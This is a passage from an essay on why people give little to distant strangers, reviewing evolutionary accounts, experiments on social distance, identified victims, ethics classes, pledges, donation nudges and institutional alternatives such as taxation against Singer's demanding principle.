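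Something similar is probably true of giving. Commonsense morality treats large gifts to strangers as optional, so most people who keep their money are probably closer to the dentist than to the man who walks past the pond. A full explanation has to cover why ordinary standards are so low and why people who adopt higher ones seldom meet them.

### An evolutionary explanation

Persson and Savulescu think natural selection shaped human altruism in small groups with simple tools, and that the limits of this altruism now affect both what people believe they owe and what motivates them.

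Altruism starts with relatives. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a parent who cares for the child helps copies of those genes to survive. People also become fond of those they meet every day and cooperate with. But strangers might accept help and never return it, so anyone who was equally generous to everybody would have been easy to exploit.

Sympathy also does not grow with the number of people in need. We can vividly imagine one person's suffering, but we feel much the same about ten people or a hundred, although helping a hundred may take a hundred times the effort. The third limit is the bias towards the near future, where the most urgent threats to survival usually lay. The fourth is the feeling that we are much less responsible for what we let happen than for what we cause.

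*Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* adds another reason, a sense of ownership, which it also traces to evolution. This sense makes people feel entitled to keep what they have earned even when somebody else needs it far more.

Evolutionary explanations like this are easy to construct after the fact. Persson and Savulescu cite the finding that women are on average more altruistic than men as evidence that altruism has a biological basis, but the difference could also come from how girls and boys are raised. Experiments can test whether people behave as the account predicts, but they can't easily show that evolution is the reason.

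### How concern falls with distance

The psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006) measured how generosity declines with social distance. They asked more than 300 students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, with a dear friend or relative at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. The students then chose between money for themselves and $75 for a person at some place on the list. The sum they would give up fell along a simple curve:

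v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is what a student would give up for person N, V is what they would give up for somebody at no distance, and k measures how steeply generosity falls with distance. The students' answers implied a k of about 0.05, which means a student would give up half of V for person 20 and a sixth of V for person 100.

This supports the first part of the evolutionary account, but the decline is too gentle to explain how little people give. Suppose the donor with $100,000 a year gave a distant stranger's good a sixth as much weight as her own. A dollar does a hundred times as much good for the stranger, so she would keep giving cash until she had $6,000 left, well below the $30,000 she needs for her job. Real strangers are more distant than person 100, and the students were giving up hypothetical money, but people still seem to care about strangers more than you would guess from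 how little they give.

People also tend to give less to help foreigners than to help their compatriots. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of twelve projects to save people from floods. On average they allocated £36,035 to each British project and £31,237, or 13 per cent less, to each foreign one. That difference is small, especially for people playing a British minister, but Americans send only about 5 per cent of their charitable giving to international affairs.

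The participants may have been unusually internationalist, since twelve said they would vote Green and none Conservative. They were also spending the government's money rather than their own. Even so, their answers suggest that people can judge foreign lives to be worth nearly as much as British ones and still do little for them.

The same 25 people lay in a brain scanner and read short headlines about real people in danger, then learned whether the victims had lived or died. Brain regions that earlier research had linked to feeling for others' pain responded more strongly to deaths than to survival only when the victims were in Britain. That fits the idea that foreign deaths move people less, though the sample was small.

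### One victim or many

The flood projects also tested whether concern grows with the number of people in need. Participants allocated an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain, about £14,900 to save five and about £23,000 to save thirty-two. They allocated only 13 per cent more for five lives than for one. For 10,812 people they allocated about £7 per person saved, but this figure means little because the £100,000 limit allowed at most £9.25. Hardly anybody chose the maximum for the smaller numbers, so the limit can't explain the pattern there.

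In the scanner, responses to British lives at risk weakened as the number of lives rose. Responses to foreign lives were weak for one person, stronger for moderate numbers and weak again for the largest. Responses to possible losses of participants' own lottery credits grew with the amount at stake.

Some psychologists have made a stronger claim, that people give *less* in total when there are more victims. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims did get less help. Sympathy did not change significantly with the size of the group, but people expected to feel less good about helping larger groups and thought they would make less difference. This agrees with Persson and Savulescu that sympathy stays flat, but suggests the decline in helping has other causes. A donor who thinks her gift is too small to matter is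 mistaken about its effect, since saving one child is worth just as much when a million others are in danger.

Researchers have long claimed that people also give more to an identified victim than to a statistical one. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found that even minimal identification increased generosity. In their laboratory study, participants were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been chosen at random than if they were about to be chosen, though participants knew nothing else about them.

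In a better-known experiment from 2005, as *Compassion Fade* describes it, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either one sick child or eight for the same total cost. A single child with a name and a face attracted the most help. But the study had only about 120 students, and a close replication with 1,835 Americans found no such effect. Participants were willing to give about $3 out of an imaginary $5 regardless of the number of children or whether they saw names and pictures. Many chose the full $5, which may have hidden some differences.

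The wider evidence is no kinder to the identified-victim effect:

- *The identifiable victim effect*, a review of 41 studies, found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, so identification explained about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in help. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, such as a photographed child in poverty.
- Maier and colleagues reanalysed the studies in that review, allowed for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and put the correlation at 0.002.
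- Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, had reported that teaching people about the effect made them give less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate that study too. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records the attempt as a failure, with an estimated effect of zero.
- In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and personal stories made people feel more, but they didn't make them willing to give more. A personal letter from parents whose child had cancer even did worse than a plain description of a hospital's work.

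Persson and Savulescu claim both that people favour concrete individuals and that they are insensitive to numbers. The first claim now has little support as an explanation of what people give. The failed replication does little to weaken the second. A person who cares equally about each child should be keener to contribute if eight can be saved for the price of one, but the 1,835 Americans were no keener to do so.

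### Later victims and victims of neglect

*Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review of research on whose lives people value most, lists closeness in time among eight features of victims that make others readier to help them. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) found that people are also impatient on their own behalf, tending to prefer smaller sums soon to larger sums later in all 61 countries studied. But somebody who takes the money now may need it, or may doubt that the larger sum will arrive. Persson and Savulescu's example of the painful operation isolates the bias better, because a day's delay hardly changes how likely the pain is, but it is a thought experiment about a person's own pain. The bias probably explains neglect of the climate better than neglect of famine, since the hungry need help now.

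The experimental evidence about causing and allowing harm is better. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people about a tennis player who hopes his rival will have an allergic reaction the night before a match. In one version he recommends the dish containing the allergen, and in the other the rival orders it himself and the player says nothing. Many judged the recommendation worse, although the intention and the result are the same.

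Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people and got the same result. Participants' ratings of how immoral the two acts were differed by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They also thought that the player who spoke up had done more to cause the illness, as Persson and Savulescu would predict. The experiment can't show that the sense of causation produces the moral judgment, because the judgment could instead produce the sense of causation. We also can't infer how much people will give to save a stranger from how they judge a silent tennis player. But of the four parts of the account, this one connects most directly to what people think they owe.

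### Aiming to be average

Schwitzgebel has a more social explanation for small gifts. He thinks most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers. His example is Max, an ethics professor who tells his class he is convinced that eating meat is wrong, answers every objection, and then eats a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. Max's discovery lowers his opinion of everyone's conduct, including his own, but because his colleagues still eat meat, he can keep eating it and still be about as good as they are.

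If this is right, it explains why ethicists with stricter views behave like everybody else. It also predicts that the donor will give roughly what her friends give, even if Singer has convinced her.

Schwitzgebel draws on experiments in which people copy what others do. Visitors to the Petrified Forest in Arizona were stealing about a ton of fossil wood a month, so Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested different signs. When a sign asked people not to take wood, 1.7 per cent took some, compared with 8 per cent when it told them that many past visitors had taken wood. Schwitzgebel also cites research on moral licensing, in which people who have done something good allow themselves to do something worse. For instance, after choosing products from a mostly environmentally friendly online shop, participants shared less money with others and were more willing to lie for money.

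He acknowledges that this proves little, so he calls his view a conjecture. Even with the worst sign, 92 per cent of visitors left the wood alone. Many of the licensing studies were small, and when researchers repeated another well-known one, they found an effect of only 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

One objection to the hypothesis that people aim to be morally average is that most already believe they are better than average. If they were aiming for the average, they could relax until they fell to it, and they don't seem to. Schwitzgebel replies that we should judge people's aims by how they adjust their behavior rather than by what they say. A student who claims to want a B+ but does no extra work after a C+ was hoping for a B+ rather than aiming for one. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a test would need an independent measure of how good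 people's conduct is.

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked more directly what people want. Eight hundred people rated their own traits and said how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well did the same for them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, than in traits like anxiety and sociability. This remained true after the researchers allowed for how good people's traits already were.

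The finding doesn't show that people are indifferent to morality, because most of us have more to gain from being less anxious than from being more honest, and we may think we are already honest enough. But someone who thinks of compassion as kindness to friends and colleagues can easily conclude that she has plenty of it while giving almost nothing to strangers.

People who do much more than their peers can also be disliked for it. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin (2012) asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave at least one negative word. The words were more negative when people expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. In a passage that Downes quotes, Schwitzgebel describes a peer who makes a sacrifice for an ethical cause as an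 "ethical threat". If large donors provoke the same reaction, people have another reason not to give so much, or at least to keep quiet about their giving.

### People who give far more

A few people do much more than their peers. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists and 176 members of the general population. Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence to find out which gifts do the most good.

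| Group | Average share of income donated |
|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 15.6 per cent |
| Organ donors | 10.5 per cent |
| General population | 3.7 per cent |

Both groups of altruists also reported more than twice as much volunteering as the general population. In a task like Jones and Rachlin's, they more often chose to give money to others, including people at a distance, and the organ donors were the more generous group. So the curve is steeper for some people than for others.

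These are self-reports, and the general population's 3.7 per cent is about twice what Americans give on average, so people may have exaggerated or the sample may have been unusually generous. Law and colleagues also chose the organ donors because they had already done something extraordinary, so the results show that some people can care this much about strangers, but not that everyone could.

The strong principle also requires far more than even exceptional people give. The effective altruists gave an average of 15.6 per cent, whereas the donor in our example would have to give 70 per cent. Individual gifts varied widely, so a few participants probably gave much more than the average, but a gift of 70 per cent would be unusual even in this group.

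The two groups seem to differ in what drives them. Effective altruists were generally better at reasoning, and organ donors had more empathy. In earlier brain scans, organ donors responded unusually strongly to other people's distress. In this study, empathy and reasoning each predicted more impartial and effective choices, and people who had both were often the most impartial. Some psychologists and philosophers, by contrast, regard empathy as an obstacle to impartial giving because it favours people who are close by or similar to us. Law and colleagues only measured empathy and reasoning, so we can't tell whether empathy leads people to give or years of giving make them more empathetic.

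### Is narrow altruism fixed?

If evolution has made human altruism narrow, it is puzzling that so many people now condemn racism, support human rights and object to cruelty to animals. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan call this the "inclusivist anomaly". Concern has spread to people and animals that can neither return a favour nor pose a threat, and explaining altruism by competition between small groups doesn't predict this.

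In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that hostility to outsiders develops when people grow up with signs of danger from other groups, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. They compare this to the way some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour takes resources to grow and is useful only when there are predators. Where life is safe and trade with strangers is profitable, people can develop a more inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, and warn that people can lose it if the dangers return or if leaders convince them that the dangers have returned.

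Across cultures, people in places with more infectious disease tend to be more suspicious of foreigners. Early humans traded over long distances, married into other groups and formed alliances, which would have been very difficult if they had feared every stranger.

Buchanan and Powell's main experimental evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Joseph Henrich and colleagues used in many societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other decides in advance which offers to accept. If the actual offer isn't among them, neither player gets anything. People made much fairer offers in societies with developed markets than in societies without them. Buchanan and Powell infer that the difference comes from institutions, since nobody supposes that the two populations have different genes for fairness.

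This is good evidence that people's treatment of strangers depends on their surroundings, but weaker evidence about sacrifice. A player may offer half because a low offer could leave him with nothing, and because the experimenter gave him the money. The comparison of disease rates may reflect other differences, since healthier places also tend to be richer and better governed.

Persson and Savulescu make two main replies in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*. The first is that public declarations have changed more than conduct has. European Union law tells member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals, yet farmers there breed and kill billions of them for food. Decades ago the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, but only a few have.

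The other reply is that hostility to outsiders is only one of altruism's limits. Parents put their own children first even when no other group threatens them, and rulers who live in luxury still give jobs to their relatives. People neglect future generations, who threaten nobody. The act-omission doctrine also excuses people from helping foreigners they have nothing against.

This second reply is convincing. The dentist has no hostility towards children in Togo, and feeling even safer wouldn't by itself lead her to send them money. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, add that when groups stop fearing each other, self-interest gives them a reason to trade. But that is no reason to care about people who have nothing to sell, and the very poor have very little to sell.

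Buchanan and Powell concede part of this. They say that favouring one's own group seems older than hostility to outsiders and seems to vary less between cultures. They also say that safe conditions make a wider morality possible but don't guarantee it.

But the persistence of small gifts doesn't show that their cause is genetic. People would also go on giving 1 per cent for generations if they copied their neighbours. People in the countries that reached 0.7 per cent have the same human nature as people in those that didn't, so politics and custom must account for much of the difference. Persson and Savulescu also use "hard-wired" in a fairly weak sense, for traits that have a genetic basis and appear in normal social conditions. This leaves open how people would behave in unusual ones.

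By 2019 the two sides disagreed less than their labels suggest. Persson and Savulescu accepted that hostility to outsiders depends on conditions, and complained that Buchanan and Powell were the pessimists, because they treat altruism itself as tied to favouritism. They argued that altruism could continue without conflict between groups, even though it may have needed such conflict to evolve. People can choose to imagine a stranger's pain, and this makes many of them want to relieve it. Persson and Savulescu still doubted that anyone could come to care as much about strangers as about their own family.

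Philosophers still disagree about whether most people have too little concern for others or merely direct it too narrowly. Powell and Buchanan stress how narrowly people direct their concern, while Persson and Savulescu think that many people also have too little of it. The study by Law and colleagues gives some support to both views. The organ donors had more empathy than other people and were more generous to strangers, as one would expect if the amount of concern matters. The effective altruists stood out more for reasoning than for empathy, and they gave away the largest share of their income.

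## Can arguments, pledges and institutions narrow the gap?

If giving depends partly on what people believe and how others around them behave, teaching, promises and laws might increase it without changing anyone's biology. Researchers have tested many such methods, but have usually measured gifts of a few dollars rather than sacrifices on the scale Singer asks for.

### Does studying ethics change what people do?

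Professional ethicists spend their working lives on moral arguments, so if arguments improve conduct, ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust tested this on much more than meat and charity, and *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarises the results. Ethicists were no more likely than other professors to donate blood, answer students' emails or keep in touch with their mothers. They were also no less likely to litter or steal library books, or to have joined the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got much the same result, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

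These comparisons can't show how studying ethics affects people. Ethicists may have started out worse than average and improved, or, as Eddy Nahmias has suggested, all of the change may have happened while they were undergraduates. Experiments on students avoid both problems, but for a long time there were hardly any. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of gifts to student charities that he could reanalyse. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to conclude anything.

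*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) then reported a much larger test with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. Singer and Cokelet had expected beforehand that a class on the ethics of meat would change what students ate, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change.

In one study, about half the students read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering that modern farming causes. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other students had a similar class on charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the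 share fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The effect lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating a little less meat, since the receipts showed only one clear case of a student becoming vegetarian.

The design had weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and all the teaching assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. They also gave students $10 to spend at a restaurant with a good vegan menu, and in each group only 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. But two-thirds of students never used the money, so this part of the study could easily have missed an effect.

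In the follow-up, most of the teaching assistants ate meat and only half the groups saw the film. The researchers had receipts for just 113 of the 730 students, and compared those 113 with 226 students who had not taken the classes. Among the 113, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, but it did not fall in the comparison group. Most of the drop came from students who had seen the film. Among those who took the classes without seeing it, meat fell only from 50 to 47 per cent of the larger purchases, which could be chance, though it also fell from 30 to 25 per cent of all their purchases.

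It is less clear how long such effects last, because the pandemic prevented the researchers from collecting data for a year or more. Andrew Jalil and two other economists studied 215 students in ten economics classes, half of which learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat purchases by students in those classes fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned roughly to the old level by the end of the year. But a later paper by Jalil's team reported a reduction that lasted three years.

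Students' beliefs changed more than their lunch purchases. In the first experiment, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group, but students' opinions barely predicted what they bought. In the follow-up, meat still made up 35 per cent of the larger purchases of students who called eating it unethical. A student who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong and then eats slightly less of it behaves better than before, but she now has a motivation gap that she didn't have when she saw nothing wrong with eating it.

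Students in the charity classes read Singer's article *The Singer Solution to World Poverty*, which argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. A week or so later, they were less inclined than the meat group to say that they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries (an average of −0.33 against 0.04, on a scale from −3 to +3). Perhaps the article annoyed them, or perhaps they had learned that Singer counts $200 a month in restaurants as a luxury and had realised how much they would have to give up. The researchers did not measure what either group gave to charity. But the contrast is what one would expect if an argument works better when acting on it requires little sacrifice, such as choosing a cheese quesadilla over a burger.

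### Arguments that raise donations

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared philosophical arguments for giving with a story about a child whose life had improved through donations. Some participants read both, and others read a control text, such as a passage from a school physics book. The story raised donations but the arguments did not, as Schwitzgebel reports in his summary, *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022).

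Perhaps the researchers had written bad arguments. So Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to whoever could write an argument that raised donations without telling a story or describing a particular victim. They received about 100 entries, tested 20, and then compared the best five with a physics text. Each participant had a one in ten chance of receiving an extra $10 and decided in advance how much of it to donate.

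Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They said that $25 can prevent somebody from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They argued that the suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of our own children, so it is good to give. People who read this argument gave an average of $3.98, compared with $2.58 for those who read the physics text. The other four arguments also led to larger average donations than the physics text, and the differences between the five were small enough to be due to chance.

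*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and two colleagues, reports this comparison with 2,161 participants. The arguments raised donations by about $1 on average. In a second experiment, which tested 90 arguments on 8,982 people, arguments that mentioned children or the specific effects of a donation worked better.

So philosophical arguments can raise donations, at least immediately after people read them. But people can accept the winning argument and still reject almost all of Singer's strong principle. They might think, for example, that a stranger's child matters only a thousandth as much as their own. Participants in these experiments also didn't have to decide whether to make a sacrifice as large as living on $30,000 a year.

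In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested an argument closer to Singer's original. They recruited 1,260 Americans and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed their checks. Participants entered a draw for $100 and said how much of the prize they would give to a highly rated poverty charity if they won. Some first read a version of the pond argument with the added claim that our preference for nearby victims is a product of evolution that we shouldn't trust. Others saw an appeal with a photograph of one poor child, and some saw both.

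| What participants saw | Average pledge out of $100 |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Photograph | $45.51 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |

The argument raised pledges by 17 per cent and the photograph by 28 per cent, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The evidence that the argument had an effect is fairly weak. Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and their main result would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-tailed test. The argument also didn't make people noticeably more likely to say they had a moral responsibility to help poor children, although people who felt that responsibility did give more.

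Participants who saw no appeal still promised more than a third of the prize. Americans give less than 2 per cent of their income, so people are evidently much more generous with money they have only a chance of winning. We can't infer that an argument that adds $6 to such a promise would add 17 per cent to what people give from their wages. Neither experiment tracked whether participants gave more the next month.

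### How many people keep a pledge?

A pledge is supposed to turn one generous decision into many years of gifts. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated how well this works for people who promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income for life. The share of them who record any donation follows this curve closely:

P = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

About 59 per cent of pledgers record a gift in the first year after their pledge, 44 per cent in the second and 29 per cent after five years. The share then levels off at about 28 per cent. Those who continue give about $8,500 a year.

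Pledgers don't have to report their gifts, so some of the others may be keeping their promise without recording it. But when the organisation surveyed people who had stopped recording donations, it found little sign that most of them were still giving. Giving What We Can's more recent *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that people drop out even faster than this model implied, though those who stay give more over time.

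Pledgers also select themselves. Somebody who already gives 10 per cent may sign to encourage friends, in which case the pledge doesn't change what that person gives. Whitfield used surveys of pledgers to estimate what they would have given anyway, and credited the organisation with only a third of their donations. Even this figure depends on the pledgers' own guesses. A randomised trial would be more reliable, but it is hard to see how researchers could randomly assign people to make a lifelong promise.

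The average pledger gives about $100,000 before retirement. Whitfield subtracts gifts that would have happened anyway and gifts to less effective charities, discounts later gifts, and estimates that each pledge adds $15,000 for highly effective charities. By GiveWell's figures, that is enough to save about three or four lives.

People who take a temporary trial pledge before the full one stay much longer than other pledgers. The trial may have helped them form a habit, or it may have screened out people who would have left. A charity should encourage everyone to start with a trial if it builds the habit, but this would achieve little if the trial only screens people out.

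Very rich people also fall short of their promises. The 256 signers of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, have promised to give away at least half their fortunes. The pledge sets no yearly amount, so it is easy to put off. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old* (2025) describes a critical report by the Institute for Policy Studies, which found that the signers' giving falls far short of that promise and that many are richer than ever.

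### Changing how charities ask

In *The impact of timing and type of donation decision on charitable giving*, Chugunova, Nicklisch and Schnapp (2025) had people earn money in an online task and asked them for a donation either before or after the work. The timing made no detectable difference, but when people were asked for a share of their future income instead of a fixed sum, more of them gave and they gave more. This is slight evidence for stating pledges as a percentage of income.

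A moral reminder can also help. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, some of the 1,662 participants had to say what they thought was morally right before deciding how much to donate. Donations rose by about 44 per cent, but the sums were tiny. The average went from about 6 cents to 8 for one charity and from 9 to 13 for the other.

Defaults strongly affect some choices, such as whether employees save for a pension. Steffen Altmann and colleagues tested their effect on giving by varying the amount already filled in on a German donation website's form, over more than 680,000 visits. Many donors gave the default amount, but the average donation didn't change, because the defaults raised some donations and lowered others. A pension default works differently, since contributions keep coming out of the employee's wages until she stops them.

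Charities often announce that a rich donor will match every gift. In a 2007 experiment, Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past donors to an American charity and found that a match raised 19 per cent more per letter. Offering three dollars for each dollar worked no better than offering one. But a match can reduce what donors themselves give. *Testing consumer theory*, by Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul, analyses a mailing in which the Bavarian State Opera asked more than 25,000 people to support a project for disadvantaged children. All the letters mentioned a lead donor. People who replied gave about €132 on average when told that this donor was simply giving €60,000, and about €92 when told that the donor would match each euro. In *Voluntary ‘donations’ versus reward-oriented ‘contributions’*, donors' own gifts were also lower when a match of €5 was available. Some people seem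 to think of the total the charity will receive and let the rich donor pay part of it.

Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene tried to change where people give instead of how much. In experiments published in 2023, they let donors divide a gift between their favourite charity and one that experts consider highly effective. Many people who wouldn't have abandoned their favourite were happy to split the money, so the effective charities received more. Caviola and Greene then built a website, Giving Multiplier, which adds a little to each gift as a reward for splitting it. Donors can keep supporting a charity they are attached to and do far more good for the same money. But this method does nothing to make them give more, and their favourite charity may lose what the other one gains.

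### Training compassion and moral judgement

Some researchers have tried to train people to care more. Helen Weng and colleagues (2013) had 41 adults practise for half an hour a day for two weeks. One group practised compassion meditation, wishing for an end to the suffering of a friend, themselves, a stranger and someone they found difficult, while the other learned to reinterpret upsetting events. Each participant then saw one player treat another unfairly in a game, and could spend up to $5 to make the unfair player compensate the victim. The compassion group spent an average of $1.14 and the other group 62 cents. The difference was large, but the sample was small and the test came right after the training. When Ute Kreplin and colleagues (2018) combined trials of meditation, they found that it increased compassion only in studies where a co-author had taught the course or the comparison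 group had received no training. So we don't know whether a meditation course would change how much anyone gives to famine relief a year later.

Artificial moral advisors are AI systems meant to help people make moral decisions. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) say that these systems could gather information about charities, point out when users' choices conflict with their own values, and suggest new ways of looking at a problem. They worry that people who just follow this advice will lose the ability to judge for themselves, so they favour advisors that ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave users to reach their own conclusions. Such an advisor could help a donor who doesn't know that her favourite charity wastes money, but it is less clear how it would help someone who knows where to give and keeps spending the money on herself, which is one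 of the failings that Landes and colleagues list. Their argument is conceptual, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether using such an advisor changes what people give.

### Could a tax make impartiality easier?

These methods all rely on the donor to give voluntarily. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought institutions could provide much of this help instead. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), he describes two standpoints each of us can take. From the impersonal standpoint everyone's life matters equally, and from the personal one our own lives and the people we love matter far more. Nagel did not expect anyone to give up the personal standpoint, so he wanted institutions to pursue the impersonal aims and let people live mostly by their personal ones. The donor would pay her taxes, the state would use them to help the badly off, and she could spend the rest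 on herself and her family with a clear conscience.

Spreading the cost among more people reduces each person's sacrifice. In the fair-share example, ten million rich people could fund the year's cash transfers by giving $1,860 each. If only 100,000 volunteered, each would have to give $186,000, which is more than the donor earns.

Suppose a woman who earns $100,000 either has to pay a $10,000 tax or has a duty to give away $10,000 voluntarily. The cost to her is about the same, since she has $90,000 left either way. The tax might leave her slightly better off, because everyone with her income pays it too, so she doesn't fall behind the people who bid against her for houses.

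The tax and the duty differ much more in how much willpower they take. Her employer deducts the tax before she sees it. To fulfil the duty, she has to choose charity over a holiday or a new kitchen, perhaps every month for forty years, while most of her neighbours give almost nothing. In his 1975 article *Libertarianism without Foundations*, Nagel held that it is acceptable to make people support the poor through automatic taxation, but unreasonable to insist that they give the same amount voluntarily where no such tax exists. This is partly because volunteers can't be sure that others will contribute, and partly because people may sensibly reject "excessive demands on the will".

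He is surely right about the difficulty. A monthly bank transfer would make giving easier in some of the ways a tax does, but the donor can cancel it, and the record of the 10 per cent pledge suggests that many people would. It is less clear that she owes nothing where there is no tax. Like the man who can't bring himself to repay a loan, she has no excuse if giving is hard only because she would rather keep the money.

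Another problem is that most of the people who need help live in other countries and can't vote for the tax. Nagel was pessimistic about the world as a whole. He thought that when inequality is as extreme as it is globally, poor people can reasonably reject any arrangement that leaves them destitute, while rich people can reasonably reject sacrifices large enough to prevent that destitution. His solution therefore works best inside rich countries, where the need is smallest.

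Governments can nevertheless move far more money than pledges can. Giving What We Can's donors and pledgers record a little over $80 million in gifts a year. Official aid fell by $40.8 billion between 2024 and 2025, about 500 times that amount. Funding aid through taxes spares individuals the effort of giving, but voters and politicians still have to support it, and they can also cancel it.

Nagel's proposal also leaves open what the donor should do until the right institutions exist. She could campaign for more aid or give her money directly. Liam Murphy, who proposed the fair-share rule, has argued that institutions are only a means to goals people should also pursue themselves, so she should do whichever helps more. If he is right, hoping for a better tax system gives her no reason to keep her money now.

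### How slavery ended

The British philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks that changes in social structure explain past moral progress better than improvements in people's motives do. His main example, in *Moral Argument Is Not Enough* (2010), is slavery. For thousands of years almost everyone accepted it as natural and unavoidable. Campaigners began to attack it in earnest in the late eighteenth century, and within about a hundred years governments had abolished most of it. People's characters can hardly have improved that quickly. Pleasants argues that objecting to slavery seemed pointless until the spread of wage labour showed people how an economy could work without slaves.

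This explains both the timing and why so many otherwise decent people had seen nothing wrong. It also fits the experiments on meat, since the students could easily change what they ate in restaurants that sold vegetarian food.

But an alternative only makes change possible. Slavery in the British colonies was still profitable for many owners when Parliament abolished it, after decades of petitions and sugar boycotts by people with unusually strong moral motives. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year, more than twice the United Nations target for aid. Britain bore the cost through taxes, naval patrols and lost trade, as Nagel would have wished, but a determined minority had to start the campaign.

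Much of the structure needed for famine relief already exists. Sending money to a poor family's mobile phone, which was impossible in 1971, now takes a few minutes. Yet Americans give a smaller share of their income than they did twenty years ago, which suggests that the lack of a practical way to help was not the main obstacle. Abolition also required little of most British people, who owned no slaves and could go on living much as before, whereas under Singer's principle well-off people would have to pay most of the cost themselves.

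### A few hundred dollars and a gap of $68,300

Suppose the donor with $100,000 a year gives the American average of $1,700. The strong principle requires $70,000, so if she accepts it, she falls $68,300 short. The table generously assumes that each method would raise her yearly giving by the same percentage as in the experiments and that the effect would last. The pledge figures use Giving What We Can's own data.

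| Method | Extra money per year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pond argument (Lindauer and colleagues) | $290 | 0.4 per cent |
| Photograph of a child (Lindauer and colleagues) | $470 | 0.7 per cent |
| Best arguments from the contest | $660 | 1.0 per cent |
| Asking what is morally right | $750 | 1.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent pledge, on average (Whitfield) | $730 | 1.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent pledge, if she keeps it | $8,300 | 12 per cent |

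The average for the pledge takes Whitfield's estimate of the extra money it raises for effective charities and spreads it over 35 years, without the discount for later gifts. It is so low because most pledgers stop recording their gifts and many of the rest would have given anyway.

The same few hundred dollars would close much more of the gap if the standard were milder. Lichtenberg thinks that people with incomes above $100,000 should give at least a few per cent. If an argument persuaded the donor to give $660 more, her giving would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent of her income. If she made a pledge and kept it, she would give well over Lichtenberg's minimum.

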